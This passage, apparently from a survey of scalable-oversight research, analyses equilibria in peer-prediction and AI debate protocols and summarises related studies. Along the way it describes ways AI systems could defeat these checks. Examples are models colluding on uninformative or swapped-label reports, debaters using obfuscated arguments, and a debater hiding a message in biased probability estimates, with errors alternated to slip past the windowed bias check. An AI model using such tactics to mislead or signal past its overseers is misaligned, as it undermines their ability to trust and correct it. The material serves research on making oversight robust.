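For a report of H, the sum of squares is 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9, so q(H,H) = 4/3 − 5/9 = 7/9 and q(H,L) = 2/3 − 5/9 = 1/9. For a report of L, the sum is 1, so q(L,H) = 2 − 1 = 1 and q(L,L) = 0 − 1 = −1.

The protocol then recommends action 1 to both agents if both reported H, and action 0 otherwise. Each agent's reward is its score times any positive number, minus whatever it would gain from the recommended action itself. If either agent takes a different action, the reward is minus infinity. An agent that expects the other to obey therefore obeys too, and cares only about its score.

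If the other agent is truthful, an agent of type H expects 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 from reporting H and 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3 from reporting L, while an agent of type L expects 1 from reporting L and 7/9 from reporting H. Both types lose 2/9 by lying, which is the squared distance between the two sets of beliefs. Truthful reporting is therefore an equilibrium, in which each agent's average payoff is 2/3 and the human gets the maximum payoff of 1.

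### The example's other equilibria

Bergemann and colleagues do not discuss what else could happen under these rules, but their numbers are enough to calculate it. Suppose an agent expects the other to report H with probability p. Reporting H earns 7/9 × p + 1/9 × (1 − p), and reporting L earns p − (1 − p). The two are equal when p = 5/6. An agent prefers to report H when p is below 5/6 and L when it is above. This rule determines whether any pattern of reporting is an equilibrium, assuming both agents obey the recommendations.

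| How the agents report | Average score | Equilibrium? | Human's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tell the truth | 2/3 each | yes | 1 |
| One always says H, the other always says L | 1/9 and 1 | yes | 1/2 |
| Each says H with probability 5/6, whatever its type | 2/3 each | yes | 1/2 |
| Type H says H with probability 3/4, type L always says H | 0.65 each | yes | 0.41 |
| Both always say H | 7/9 each | no | 1/2 |
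| Both say the opposite of the truth | −2/9 each | no | 1/2 |

When one agent always says H and the other always says L, the protocol always recommends action 0, which is right half the time. The agent that says H earns 1/9 and would earn −1 by switching to L. The agent that says L earns 1 and would earn 7/9 by switching to H. An agent that could commit to "always L" before the other chose would prefer this equilibrium to the truthful one, where it earns 2/3.

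The equilibrium with probability 5/6 gives each agent the same reward as truthful reporting, so the agents have no incentive to prefer honesty. Their reports contain no information about the state, and the human again gets 1/2.

In the fourth row, the human does worse than by ignoring the agents. When an agent is of type H, the other says H with probability 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/6, which makes the first agent indifferent between its two reports, so it can randomise. When an agent is of type L, the other is certain to be of type H and says H with probability only 3/4, so the type L agent's best response is to say H. Two reports of H are then more likely when the state is 0 (3/4) than when it is 1 (9/16), and the human's payoff is 13/32.

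In two further equilibria, which are mirror images of each other, the agents lie only some of the time and the human gets 13/16. That makes seven equilibria in all, and none gives the two agents a higher total payoff than telling the truth does.

If both agents always said H, each would score 7/9, more than by telling the truth, but this is unstable because an agent that expects the other to say H can score 1 by saying L. The quadratic score discourages this kind of agreement here because type L is so confident that the other agent is type H. With other numbers, as in the product example, the constant report is an equilibrium.

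Larger rewards do not remove any of the bad equilibria. Multiplying every score by a thousand multiplies an agent's gain from honesty when the other agent is honest, but it also multiplies the agent's loss from leaving a bad equilibrium when the other agent does not.

### Why swapped labels are hard to rule out

In the last row of the table, inverted reporting is no longer an equilibrium. If both agents plan to invert their reports, an agent of type H earns −1/3 by following the plan and 1/3 by reporting H instead. The score has this effect because the designer knows what each type believes and has built those beliefs into it. An overseer often lacks that knowledge, and without it inverted reporting is an equilibrium again.

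Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, prove a precise version of this. Suppose that the protocol knows nothing about the players' *priors*, meaning the probabilities they give to each combination of findings before they look. Take any set of strategies and any relabelling of the findings, such as swapping "flawed" and "fine". Then two things hold:

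- The original strategies are a strict equilibrium under every prior if and only if the relabelled strategies are too.
- For each player, there is at least one prior under which the original strategies pay that player no more than the relabelled ones.

A truthful protocol of this kind therefore cannot always reward truthful reports strictly more than every relabelling of them. The only exceptions are trivial protocols, in which a truthful report does not depend on what the player found. If the protocol can rely on the players being interchangeable, the result applies only to relabellings that all the players share.

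The proof compares two worlds that the protocol cannot distinguish. In one, a tenth of the code is flawed and the reviewers invert their findings. In the other, nine tenths is flawed and the reviewers are honest. Both worlds produce mostly reports of "flawed", with the same pattern of agreement, so every reviewer earns the same in both. Now suppose that honesty always paid strictly more than inversion. Honest reviewers would then earn more when a tenth of the code is flawed than when nine tenths is, because in the second case they earn only what inverting reviewers earn in the first. Swapping the proportions gives the opposite result by the same argument, so the assumption contradicts itself.

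Knowing the prior helps only if swapping the labels changes it. In the original reviewer example, half the code is flawed and both kinds of mistake are equally common, so swapping the labels changes nothing, and no payment rule based only on the reports can distinguish honest reports from inverted ones. Having more than two labels allows more relabellings. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) notes that its own peer-prediction scheme has one equilibrium for every permutation of the labels, so ten labels would give more than 3.6 million equilibria.

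Kong and Schoenebeck consider relabelling unnatural and risky. It takes as much effort as honesty and earns the players nothing extra. Models trained on human language share a strong convention about what "flawed" means, and two models that only maximize reward have no reason to abandon it. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement* similarly argues that nobody gains by switching to the swapped labels if most participants start out honest. The argument reverses once a majority has switched. Relabelling therefore seems unlikely to arise by accident, but the payments would not deter models that were trying to mislead the overseer and had some way to coordinate.

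### Designs in which honesty pays best

The "always fine" equilibrium is a more natural worry because it takes no effort and often earns a high reward. Later designs keep it as an equilibrium but make it unattractive.

Dasgupta and Ghosh do this by asking each person many similar yes-or-no questions. The reward for a question is 1 if two people agree on it and 0 if they don't, minus the rate at which they would agree by chance, which the designer can estimate by comparing their answers to different questions. In the example of the two code reviewers, honest reviewers agree on the same piece of code 82% of the time and on unrelated pieces 50% of the time, so each earns 0.32 on average. Reviewers who always report "fine" always agree on both, so they earn nothing. The designer doesn't need to know the prior, and honest reviewers would still earn about 0.12 if only a tenth of the code were flawed.

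"Always fine" remains an equilibrium because a reviewer whose colleague always reports "fine" earns zero on average, whatever its own report is. Inversion also remains an equilibrium and still earns 0.32.

Kong and Schoenebeck explain why this works and extend it to questions with more than two answers. They pay each player according to the *mutual information* between its reports and another player's, which measures how much one set of reports helps in predicting the other. A player cannot increase this quantity by ignoring or garbling a finding. When there are many similar questions, their scheme makes honesty a dominant strategy, and if at least one other player is honest, honesty pays strictly more than any other strategy except relabelling the answers. But honesty is not the only equilibrium. If the other players' reports carry no information, every strategy earns zero, so no player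 has a reason to switch to honesty.

With only one question, the designer cannot estimate chance agreement by comparing answers across questions. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, study the case where the designer knows the prior and each player has two possible findings. By choosing the scoring rule carefully and modifying the method slightly, the designer can in general make honesty pay more than any other equilibrium. The exception must be a prior that stays the same when the labels are swapped, since honesty and inversion then earn the same. For a designer who doesn't know the prior, Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, give a scheme in which honesty earns as much as any relabelling and strictly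 more than every other equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) uses a market in which uninformative reports earn exactly zero, but acknowledges that the uninformative equilibria remain.

Small adjustments can also make things worse. Kong and Schoenebeck discuss subtracting the score that the prior alone would have received, so that a report is scored only on how much it improves the forecast. The subtracted amount depends only on the other agent's report, so the equilibria stay the same but their scores change. In the H and L example, truthful reporting then scores 1/24 and the 5/6 equilibrium scores −1/24, which breaks the tie in favour of the truth. But the equilibrium in which one agent always says H and the other always says L now gives them 17/72 and 1/8, so both score higher than they would by being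 truthful. Kong and Schoenebeck likewise find that this adjustment does not guarantee that truthful reporting scores highest.

All these results assume that players have only one thing to report. Suppose the two reviewers can also see whether the code contains comments, half of it does, and comments are unrelated to flaws. If both report "flawed" whenever comments are missing, they always agree on the same piece of code and agree half the time on unrelated pieces. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, each earns 0.5, compared with 0.32 for honesty, and neither gains by deviating alone. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove that when players can observe more than one signal, no universal peer-prediction scheme makes honesty the equilibrium that is best for everyone in all the settings it is meant to cover. They find that simply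 checking some reports against the truth can do better.

For language models, this objection seems more serious than relabelling. A model reads the whole file, so it can detect length, style and formatting as well as any flaws. Training that rewards agreement could lead several models to base their answers on whichever feature they all detect most reliably, even if none of them intends to deceive.

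### Peer prediction with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) tested peer scoring on language models that answer questions in free text. These models are the *participants*. A separate and often much smaller model, the *expert*, supplies the forecasts, so the designer does not have to know the participants' beliefs, unlike in Bergemann and colleagues' example.

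To score participant A against participant B, the expert first estimates the probability of B's exact answer after seeing B's answers to three other questions. It then repeats the estimate after also seeing A's answers. A's score is the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first, summed over all the participants A could help to predict. The idea is that well-informed answers help to predict poorly informed ones but not the other way around, since someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will make mistakes.

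Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same prior, honesty is an equilibrium and rewards every model at least as much as any other equilibrium. As in Kong and Schoenebeck's scheme, a relabelling loses no information, so it ties with honesty. A second theorem replaces the shared prior with a requirement for large, varied pools of participants and experts. It shows only that honesty is an approximate equilibrium, and does not compare its rewards with those of other equilibria. With four possible answers, moderate disagreement between priors and a tolerance of 0.1, the theorem's formula for pool size can require about 720 participants and as many experts.

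In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, one with a high peer-prediction score and one with a low score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on direct ratings of each answer from a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

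Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores separate honest models from ones prompted to give convincing false answers. Direct judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the gap was more than a hundredfold. Surprisingly, weaker experts often did better. They suggest that a weak expert cannot work out the answer itself, so it relies more on the participant's answer, and a misleading answer therefore harms its forecast more.

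The results varied by subject and expert. Average scores by domain correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80), hardly at all in the humanities (0.02), and negatively in general knowledge (−0.56). In a separate comparison of individual answers, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 for a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 for a 7-billion-parameter expert. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by trying several on a small set of questions with known answers. This is sensible advice, but it means the method needs some outside checking in practice.

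The experiments also do not establish which equilibrium models would reach. In the training experiment, the answers came from four copies of one model, and only one copy was told to deceive, so honest answers were in the majority from the start. The training used a fixed set of scored answers, so the participants could not adapt to one another. Qiu and colleagues state that their theorems address a single deceiver and do not cover collusion.

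Qiu and colleagues' closest test of a bad equilibrium varied the number of deceptive participants from one to three out of four. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deception earned more than honesty once at least half the participants were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, they compared each participant's score with what it would have earned if it alone had switched strategy, the comparison that defines an equilibrium. Honesty earned more overall, even when three of the four were deceptive. In a further test with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from three different families, weak experts could also tell the two groups apart.

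The deceptive models in these tests each invented a plausible falsehood, which isn't the best way to exploit the scoring. Qiu and colleagues did not test the strategies that the theory identifies as equilibria, in which participants all give the same stock answer, swap labels consistently or agree on a superficial feature of the question. The result with the small expert is therefore evidence that the scoring works against uncoordinated lying, but it provides little evidence about coordinated play.

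### Honest models that share a mistake

Agreement between models can mislead an overseer even when every model is honest. Two models may reach the same wrong conclusion because they learned from similar data, and each then reports what it found. This involves no collusion or bad equilibrium, and full implementation would not prevent it, because a protocol can at best deliver an accurate record of what the models found.

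Suppose the code reviewers are each still right 90% of the time, but on half of the code they always reach the same conclusion, right or wrong. When both report "flawed", the chance of a flaw is then 94%, down from 98.8% with independent errors, so the overseer is wrong about five times as often. The reviewers also agree 91% of the time instead of 82%, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule would raise their reward from 0.32 to 0.41, even though their agreement is weaker evidence.

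Real models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, made the same mistake on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, so an overseer who saw only that record might well suspect collusion.

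Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at what this means for models that judge other models. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so they measured how far agreement exceeds that level:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A value of 0 means that two models agree no more than chance, which is the agreement expected of independent models with the same accuracies. Nine judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. The relationship weakened but did not disappear when Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. One judge rated a smaller model from its own family as 71% correct and a larger model from another company as 67% correct, although the larger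 one was more accurate. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

The models in both studies are old, but newer work has found the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select the correct answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models shared some confident wrong answers to hard science questions. That comparison covers only 46 questions, so it is suggestive at best.

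Part of this agreement comes from the questions themselves, since almost any model will choose a tempting wrong option. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by measuring how often two models give the same wrong answer, out of all the cases where at least one is wrong, and comparing that with the expected rate, estimated from the other models. A pair that exceeds this baseline has something in common beyond the difficulty of the questions, though the measure can't distinguish shared training from coordination.

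An overseer could distinguish collusion from a shared mistake by questioning each model in isolation and no longer rewarding agreement. An innocent shared mistake should persist, while false reports that the models gave only for the reward should become less common. The test would miss models that mislead the overseer for reasons other than the reward. Better rules and rewards can discourage collusion, but correcting a shared mistake requires models that fail in different ways or information from outside the models.

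## Where dishonest equilibria survive in debate

Cross-checking rewards AI systems for agreeing, so two of them can gain by agreeing on something false. Debate removes that incentive by having them compete for a human judge's verdict. In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, nobody assigns the debaters sides, so both may give the same answer. A debater only has to show that one step in the other's case is wrong, so the debate follows a single line of argument to a point the judge can check.

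Irving and colleagues compared judging a debate to judging a game of Go, where an amateur can't evaluate a professional's moves but can count the score at the end. They proved that if the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any question in the complexity class PSPACE, which includes problems that would take exponentially long to check in full.

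The one experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used a judge that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Two debaters, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, took turns revealing pixels. The judge identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the pixels. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the debate left the judge only two digits to choose between, although the dishonest debater could pick the most promising of the nine wrong digits.

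### What a zero-sum game guarantees

Let u(s, t) be the first debater's average payoff when it plays strategy s and its opponent plays t. The opponent gets −u(s, t). Suppose the game has two equilibria, (s, t) and (s′, t′). Then

u(s, t) ≥ u(s′, t) ≥ u(s′, t′).

The first inequality holds because the first debater can't gain by leaving (s, t). The second holds because the opponent, who wants u to be low, can't gain by leaving (s′, t′). The same argument with the equilibria swapped gives u(s′, t′) ≥ u(s, t′) ≥ u(s, t), so all four payoffs are equal.

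Each debater therefore gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, an amount called the *value* of the game. The strategies are also interchangeable. If (s, t) and (s′, t′) are equilibria, so are (s′, t) and (s, t′), so the debaters don't need to agree on which equilibrium to play. And because their payoffs always add up to zero, the debaters can't both gain by changing strategies together, whereas the two code reviewers could both gain by switching together to "always fine".

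This remains true if the debaters meet repeatedly and remember earlier debates. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but warned that they could then collude on lies that sound consistent.

None of these properties concerns the truth. Suppose that lying to an honest opponent costs the liar c on average, and that two liars draw. The first debater's payoffs are:

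| | Opponent is honest | Opponent lies |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | 0 | c |
| **Lies** | −c | 0 |

If c is positive, honesty is better whatever the opponent does, and the only equilibrium is for both to be honest. If c is negative, the only equilibrium is for both to lie. If c is zero, every entry in the table is zero and all four combinations are equilibria. In that case, with ties broken at random, the overseer gets the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on which equilibrium the debaters play.

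A dishonest strategy can survive in debate if it only draws. When the rules treat both debaters alike, the value of the game is zero, so any strategy that guarantees a draw on average is part of an equilibrium. Such draws come mainly from obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate.

### Wrong answers that tie with one another

Draws can also arise because the judge has limited patience. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, call a debate truth-promoting only if every equilibrium leads to the true answer. They test this on a simple model where debaters take turns revealing true facts. The judge updates correctly on each fact, but can take in only a fixed number and doesn't account for the debaters choosing which facts to reveal. Each debater names a probability at the start and does better the closer that probability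 is to the judge's final estimate, relative to the opponent's.

In a small case of their model, the judge estimates the probability that exactly one of two pumps has failed. Both have failed, so the right answer is 0%. The judge believes that each pump fails one time in ten, independently, so the initial estimate is 18%. Each debater may reveal one fact, relevant or not. If the judge learns that one pump has failed, the estimate rises to 90%, because the other probably works. If the judge learns that both have failed, it falls to 0%.

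The result depends on who speaks last. A debater that wants a high estimate and speaks last can get 90%, either by revealing a failure or by leaving its opponent's revelation unanswered. If its opponent speaks last, the debater that wants a high estimate does best to reveal something irrelevant, and the estimate stays at 18%. Kovařík and Carey prove that when a coin decides the order, every answer between 18% and 90% is optimal, so a debater can say 20% or 85% and expect the same payoff. The true answer is outside this range, and a debater that gives it loses on average to one that says 50%. If each debater could reveal two facts, whichever one wanted a low estimate could show both failures, and the truth would be the only equilibrium answer.

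Kovařík and Carey suggest a warning sign: if swapping the order of the debaters changes their payoffs a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth. But a debate can also be far from the truth when the order makes no difference. Suppose the question is whether all ten parts of a machine work, and they all do. The judge starts out giving each part an independent 50% chance of working, and each debater can reveal five facts. The honest debater shows five working parts, and its opponent says nothing relevant. Whoever goes first, the judge ends up giving a probability of 1/32 that the whole machine works, and this is the only equilibrium answer even though the true answer is yes.

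Stalling works similarly. A dishonest debater raises an unlikely-sounding problem with an equally unlikely solution, and the honest debater has to spend one or more turns explaining it away.

A debate always has a single equilibrium answer when the facts are independent pieces of evidence about the question, because each debater reveals its strongest ones and the order makes no difference. Even then, the answer is right only if the evidence the two sides didn't have time to present happens to balance.

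The model leaves out a debater's ability to make a broad claim and let its opponent look for an exception. For example, a debater could claim that "all ten parts work", which one broken part would refute. Kovařík and Carey think such claims are critical to debate's success. Their examples are better read as a list of what a real protocol has to prevent than as a forecast of how debates will go.

### Biased judges and unchallenged lies

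Random mistakes by the judge reduce the penalty for lying, but if the mistakes are predictable, lying can be rewarded. When the judge already believes a falsehood and no short argument will correct that belief, c is negative for that question, and both debaters do best to assert the falsehood.

The digit experiment shows how debaters find such weaknesses. When the judge was shown random pixels, its errors were spread fairly widely. In debates, successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, such as the claim that a 5 was an 8. Irving and colleagues think this happened because debaters could reveal only the digit's own pixels. An honest debater could not point to a gap where an 8 would have had a stroke.

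They suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, training judges, or identifying the questions that people judge badly. A vote helps if judges make different mistakes but not if they share a prejudice. Buhl and colleagues' safety case assumes that human judgment rewards correct answers reliably enough across the questions that people will actually judge.

Debaters also need to be about equally able, since a much stronger one could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Training a single model to play both sides mostly solves this, but it doesn't help when neither side can find the flaw in an argument.

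A lie can also survive because nobody challenges it, even though a challenge would win. Irving and colleagues describe how this might happen in training. Both debaters become honest and gradually forget how to expose lies because they never encounter any. Then one starts lying and wins. Buhl and colleagues worry about a deliberate version, in which a model avoids using a good counterargument because it doesn't want humans to know about it. Neither case is an equilibrium, because the opponent could gain by challenging the lie, so a proof that every equilibrium is honest doesn't rule them out.

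Buhl and colleagues propose freezing one debater and continuing to train the other against it as a partial check for the deliberate version. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't relying on its opponent's silence. But the check could miss a counterargument that the second debater still refuses to try.

### Can honesty be the only equilibrium?

A harder problem arises if a clever enough debater can always find another convincing reply. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski considers a judge who is easily misled but can recognise a mistake once someone explains it. Demski assumes that every bad argument has a *defeater*, an explanation of what is wrong with it that the judge would accept.

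In Demski's non-zero-sum version of debate, the judge scores each statement as it is made. A debater gains 1 point if its reply appears to defeat the previous statement and loses 2 if its opponent then appears to defeat that reply. Either side may concede at any time, and after each turn the debate ends with probability p.

The larger penalty is meant to stop a losing debater from lying in the hope of having the last word. If the penalty were 1, a false reply would earn 1 point immediately and lose it only if the debate continued, for an average gain of 1 − (1 − p) = p. Lying would then beat conceding, which earns nothing. With a penalty of 2, the average gain is 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is negative when p is below one half. It is then an equilibrium for debaters to be honest and concede when they have no honest reply.

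But Demski recognised that the honest equilibrium may not be the only one. The judge might also accept false rebuttals of honest arguments. A debater that exposes a lie then gains 1 point but risks losing 2 to a dishonest rebuttal, so it should expose the lie only if the rebuttal has less than a 50% chance of working. If the chance is higher, it does better to concede and let the lie stand.

Rohin Shah pointed out in the comments on the essay that this lets the first debater open with a lie and win a concession. He also objected more generally that if every argument, honest or dishonest, has a rebuttal the judge would accept, then no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium. To the debaters, the game consists of statements that other statements can defeat, and nothing in that structure distinguishes the honest ones, so every honest strategy has an equivalent that is at least sometimes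 dishonest. Swapped labels cause the same problem in peer scoring.

Shah argued that ordinary zero-sum scoring is enough to make honesty the only equilibrium if, before the debate ends, honest arguments reach a point that the judge won't let anyone rebut, because the honest side then always gets the last word. If this condition holds for most questions but not all, honesty is usually the better strategy, but on some questions a dishonest strategy does just as well.

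Demski noted another loophole. If the question is what 2 + 2 equals, a dishonest debater could ignore its opponent's proof that the answer is 4 and build an endless argument that it is 5. Shah's solution was to make the debate explore both sides' arguments, which takes about twice the resources.

Demski eventually conceded that the case for the −2/+1 scoring needed some rather odd assumptions. But he was reluctant to assume that some honest arguments have no convincing rebuttal, because people may be too easy to manipulate. He preferred to assume that false rebuttals exist but are harder to find than true ones. He acknowledged that this is an argument about training rather than equilibrium, since players in an exact equilibrium would already know every effective lie. He also thought it would be hard to become confident that the assumption holds.

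### One verdict, many winning arguments

Suppose a protocol avoids all these problems and every equilibrium gives the correct verdict. If the overseer cares only about the verdict, this is full implementation. It is rarely unique implementation, because a true conclusion usually has many sound arguments for it and a debater can choose among them.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study what a debater can do with that choice. In their example, a debater arguing about whether a bridge is unsafe can win with accurate evidence while favouring evidence that hints at neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about. The choice of evidence carries a message, unlike the code reviewer's choice between "flawed" and "defective", which was harmless because it meant nothing.

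In Holland and colleagues' model, a debater has a *task objective*, which is to win, and a *latent objective*, which is any other goal it has in the debate. It pursues the latent objective while keeping its chance of winning above some threshold. They take the latent objective to be disclosure, measured as the number of bits that the judge's record of the debate reveals about a hidden yes-or-no fact.

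They apply this to an existing protocol with cross-examination. A prover claims that a long computation, some of whose steps may depend on human judgment, outputs 1 with probability at least 2/3. The debate goes through the computation one step at a time:

1. The prover reports the probability that the next bit is 1.
2. A cross-examiner makes its own estimate. If the two differ too much, it stops the debate, and the judge takes samples to see whether the prover was wrong.
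3. Otherwise the protocol draws the bit at random using the prover's figure, and the debate moves on.

A prover can hide a message in its probability estimates by estimating each probability honestly, then adding a small amount Δ if the hidden fact is true and subtracting Δ if it is false. The protocol has to tolerate some error because both sides estimate from samples. The tolerance depends on a number d, which is at least 150 and grows with the computation's sensitivity to small errors. If Δ is below 1/(16d), the prover's chance of winning against an honest cross-examiner stays within about 0.013 of the true probability that the computation outputs 1. If Δ is much larger, the cross-examiner is likely to catch the prover.

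Disclosure grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where Δ is the bias and T is the number of rounds, until the record fully reveals the hidden fact. The result assumes that no step is close to certain, since a nearly certain step leaves little room for bias.

Short debates seem fairly safe from this strategy. With d at its minimum of 150, Δ must stay below 1/2,400, and Δ²T doesn't reach 1 until the debate has lasted nearly six million rounds. A debate that long is conceivable, because a round in this model can correspond to a single token of an AI system's output. But the calculation covers only small biases in reported probabilities. A debater choosing among whole arguments in ordinary language could probably convey much more in far fewer steps.

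Holland and colleagues offer a partial remedy: the cross-examiner may also object to a bias that persists over the last W rounds. A steady bias is easier to detect over a long window because random errors tend to cancel out. They prove that, under this rule, a prover with a bias of at least 1/(d√W) wins at most 1 time in 150, while an unbiased prover with a true claim still wins at least 3 times in 5. Making the window four times as long halves the bias that can go undetected, but the judge has to audit more rounds.

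The check looks only at the average error, so a debater could get around it by alternating the direction of its errors. If the hidden fact is true, the debater reports slightly high in odd rounds and slightly low in even ones, and if the fact is false, it does the reverse. The errors cancel over the window, but anyone who knows the pattern can still tell whether the fact is true. Holland and colleagues say their guarantee limits the strategy they studied and doesn't make the transcript confidential.

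*Unexploitable search*, a 2025 proposal from the UK AI Security Institute, takes a different approach to the same freedom. Its concern is an AI system that picks, from many acceptable answers, the ones that help it later, such as code with a subtle security hole. The proposed solution is a second game that makes the system's choices hard to predict:

1. Bob secretly chooses a test that labels some outputs "evil".
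2. Alice, without seeing the test, produces an output.
3. If the test doesn't label her output evil, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce a similarly good output that passes.

If Alice favours a particular kind of output, Bob can choose a test that catches it. If computing power is unlimited and every answer is either acceptable or not, the only equilibrium has Alice choosing among all the acceptable outputs with equal probability, so she can't use the choice to send a message or pursue a plan. If every bad output also has a good one close to it that scores about as well, at least half of her outputs will be good.

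A guarantee of one half is weak, and a critic commenting on the proposal argued that the game could make things worse. Bob could choose a test that labels *good* outputs evil, which would push an otherwise well-behaved Alice towards bad outputs. The critic preferred to penalise the system for straying from what a careful human would have written. The proposers replied that harmless outputs are far more varied than harmful ones, so random choice should mostly produce harmless ones. They also objected that the critic's alternative needs a steady supply of human work and would limit the system to human level.

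*Unexploitable search* is still a proposal. It gives a proof sketch for players of unlimited ability but reports no experiments. It leaves open whether the game still works when the players have limited computing power and data, and it notes that Alice and Bob might collude if they share a hidden aim. It suggests training a model to write vulnerable code, then checking whether the game brings the rate of vulnerabilities back to normal.

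## Obfuscated arguments and the prover-estimator protocol

Debate relies on an honest debater being able to lead the judge to the flaw in a false argument. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described experiments in which this could fail, with human debaters arguing about physics problems before human judges. Barnes and Christiano found remedies for several dishonest tactics. They countered evasive answers with a strict format of claims and objections, and ambiguous wording by letting the opponent question a copy of the debater that did not know how the debate had continued.

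They found no remedy for the *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with a fatal error that neither debater can locate. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they studied.

The debater starts with the answer it has to defend and looks for a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. It asserts this claim in support of the answer, then defends the claim in the same way, and so on. After many repetitions, its argument probably includes several false claims, but neither the debater nor its opponent knows which ones. The opponent can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

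Honest arguments can look much like obfuscated ones. Barnes and Christiano laid out some honest arguments for comparison, and each already had around 30 claims when less than half of it was filled in. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. Almost every claim in an obfuscated argument is true, as is every claim in an honest one, so a judge who checks a few claims will rarely see a difference.

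### A number with no factors

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with an example from number theory, though they don't think this particular case would defeat a debate. Suppose the question is whether a certain 617-digit number is prime. A computer can quickly establish that it is not, using a test that detects composite numbers without finding their factors. Finding the factors is much harder, and RSA encryption depends on that difficulty.

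The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. In the version in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator paper, the dishonest debater divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one does. If the opponent challenges an interval, the dishonest debater divides it into smaller intervals and makes the same claim about each. An opponent that could always choose an interval containing a factor could factor the number.

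Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and the opponent can ask the judge to check one. If the opponent has to guess, it finds the error one time in 1,000. If the judge accepts any argument in which the opponent fails to find an error, the liar wins 99.9% of the time. If the judge is suspicious and rejects long arguments, a dishonest opponent can defeat an honest debater by insisting that the argument contains a hidden error. If the judge declares a draw, lying carries almost no penalty, and this allows dishonest equilibria to survive in a zero-sum debate.

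Barnes and Christiano concluded that a debate can be trusted only if a random search would probably find a flaw. The argument must therefore be short, or robust enough that its conclusion holds unless many of its steps are wrong. Later protocols rely on one of these two properties.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) relies on arguments short enough to write out. One debater writes its complete argument in steps that a person could check. The other accepts the argument or points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. The protocol is *doubly efficient* because the honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation and the judge needs far less. The honest debater can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

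The interval trick fails here because the liar has to show the division for every number in the interval, not just claim that the interval contains no factor. For a 617-digit number, no computer could write down all those divisions. If an argument is short enough to write out, the opponent can check it step by step until it finds the error. This assumes that the debaters can predict how a person would judge each step.

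For example, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn. The first debater reviews the literature and, for each study it excludes, gives the probability that a human rater would see a clear flaw in it. If the first debater says 75% and its opponent objects, raters judge that study. The first debater wins if the proportion of raters who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the review, but it may still be very large. In the proof, the judge takes 192d² log 100 samples, where d grows with the conclusion's sensitivity to small errors. With d = 150, that is about 20 million samples. Making the protocol practical would mean accepting a weaker guarantee than the one proved.

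A different result suggests that the judge's reading time need not be the main obstacle. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose the debate concerns a computation made up of s elementary logical operations. Alice writes down the result of each one, and Bob gives the location of an alleged error. The judge reads the location, the disputed result and its two inputs, for a total of

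log₂ s + 3 bits.

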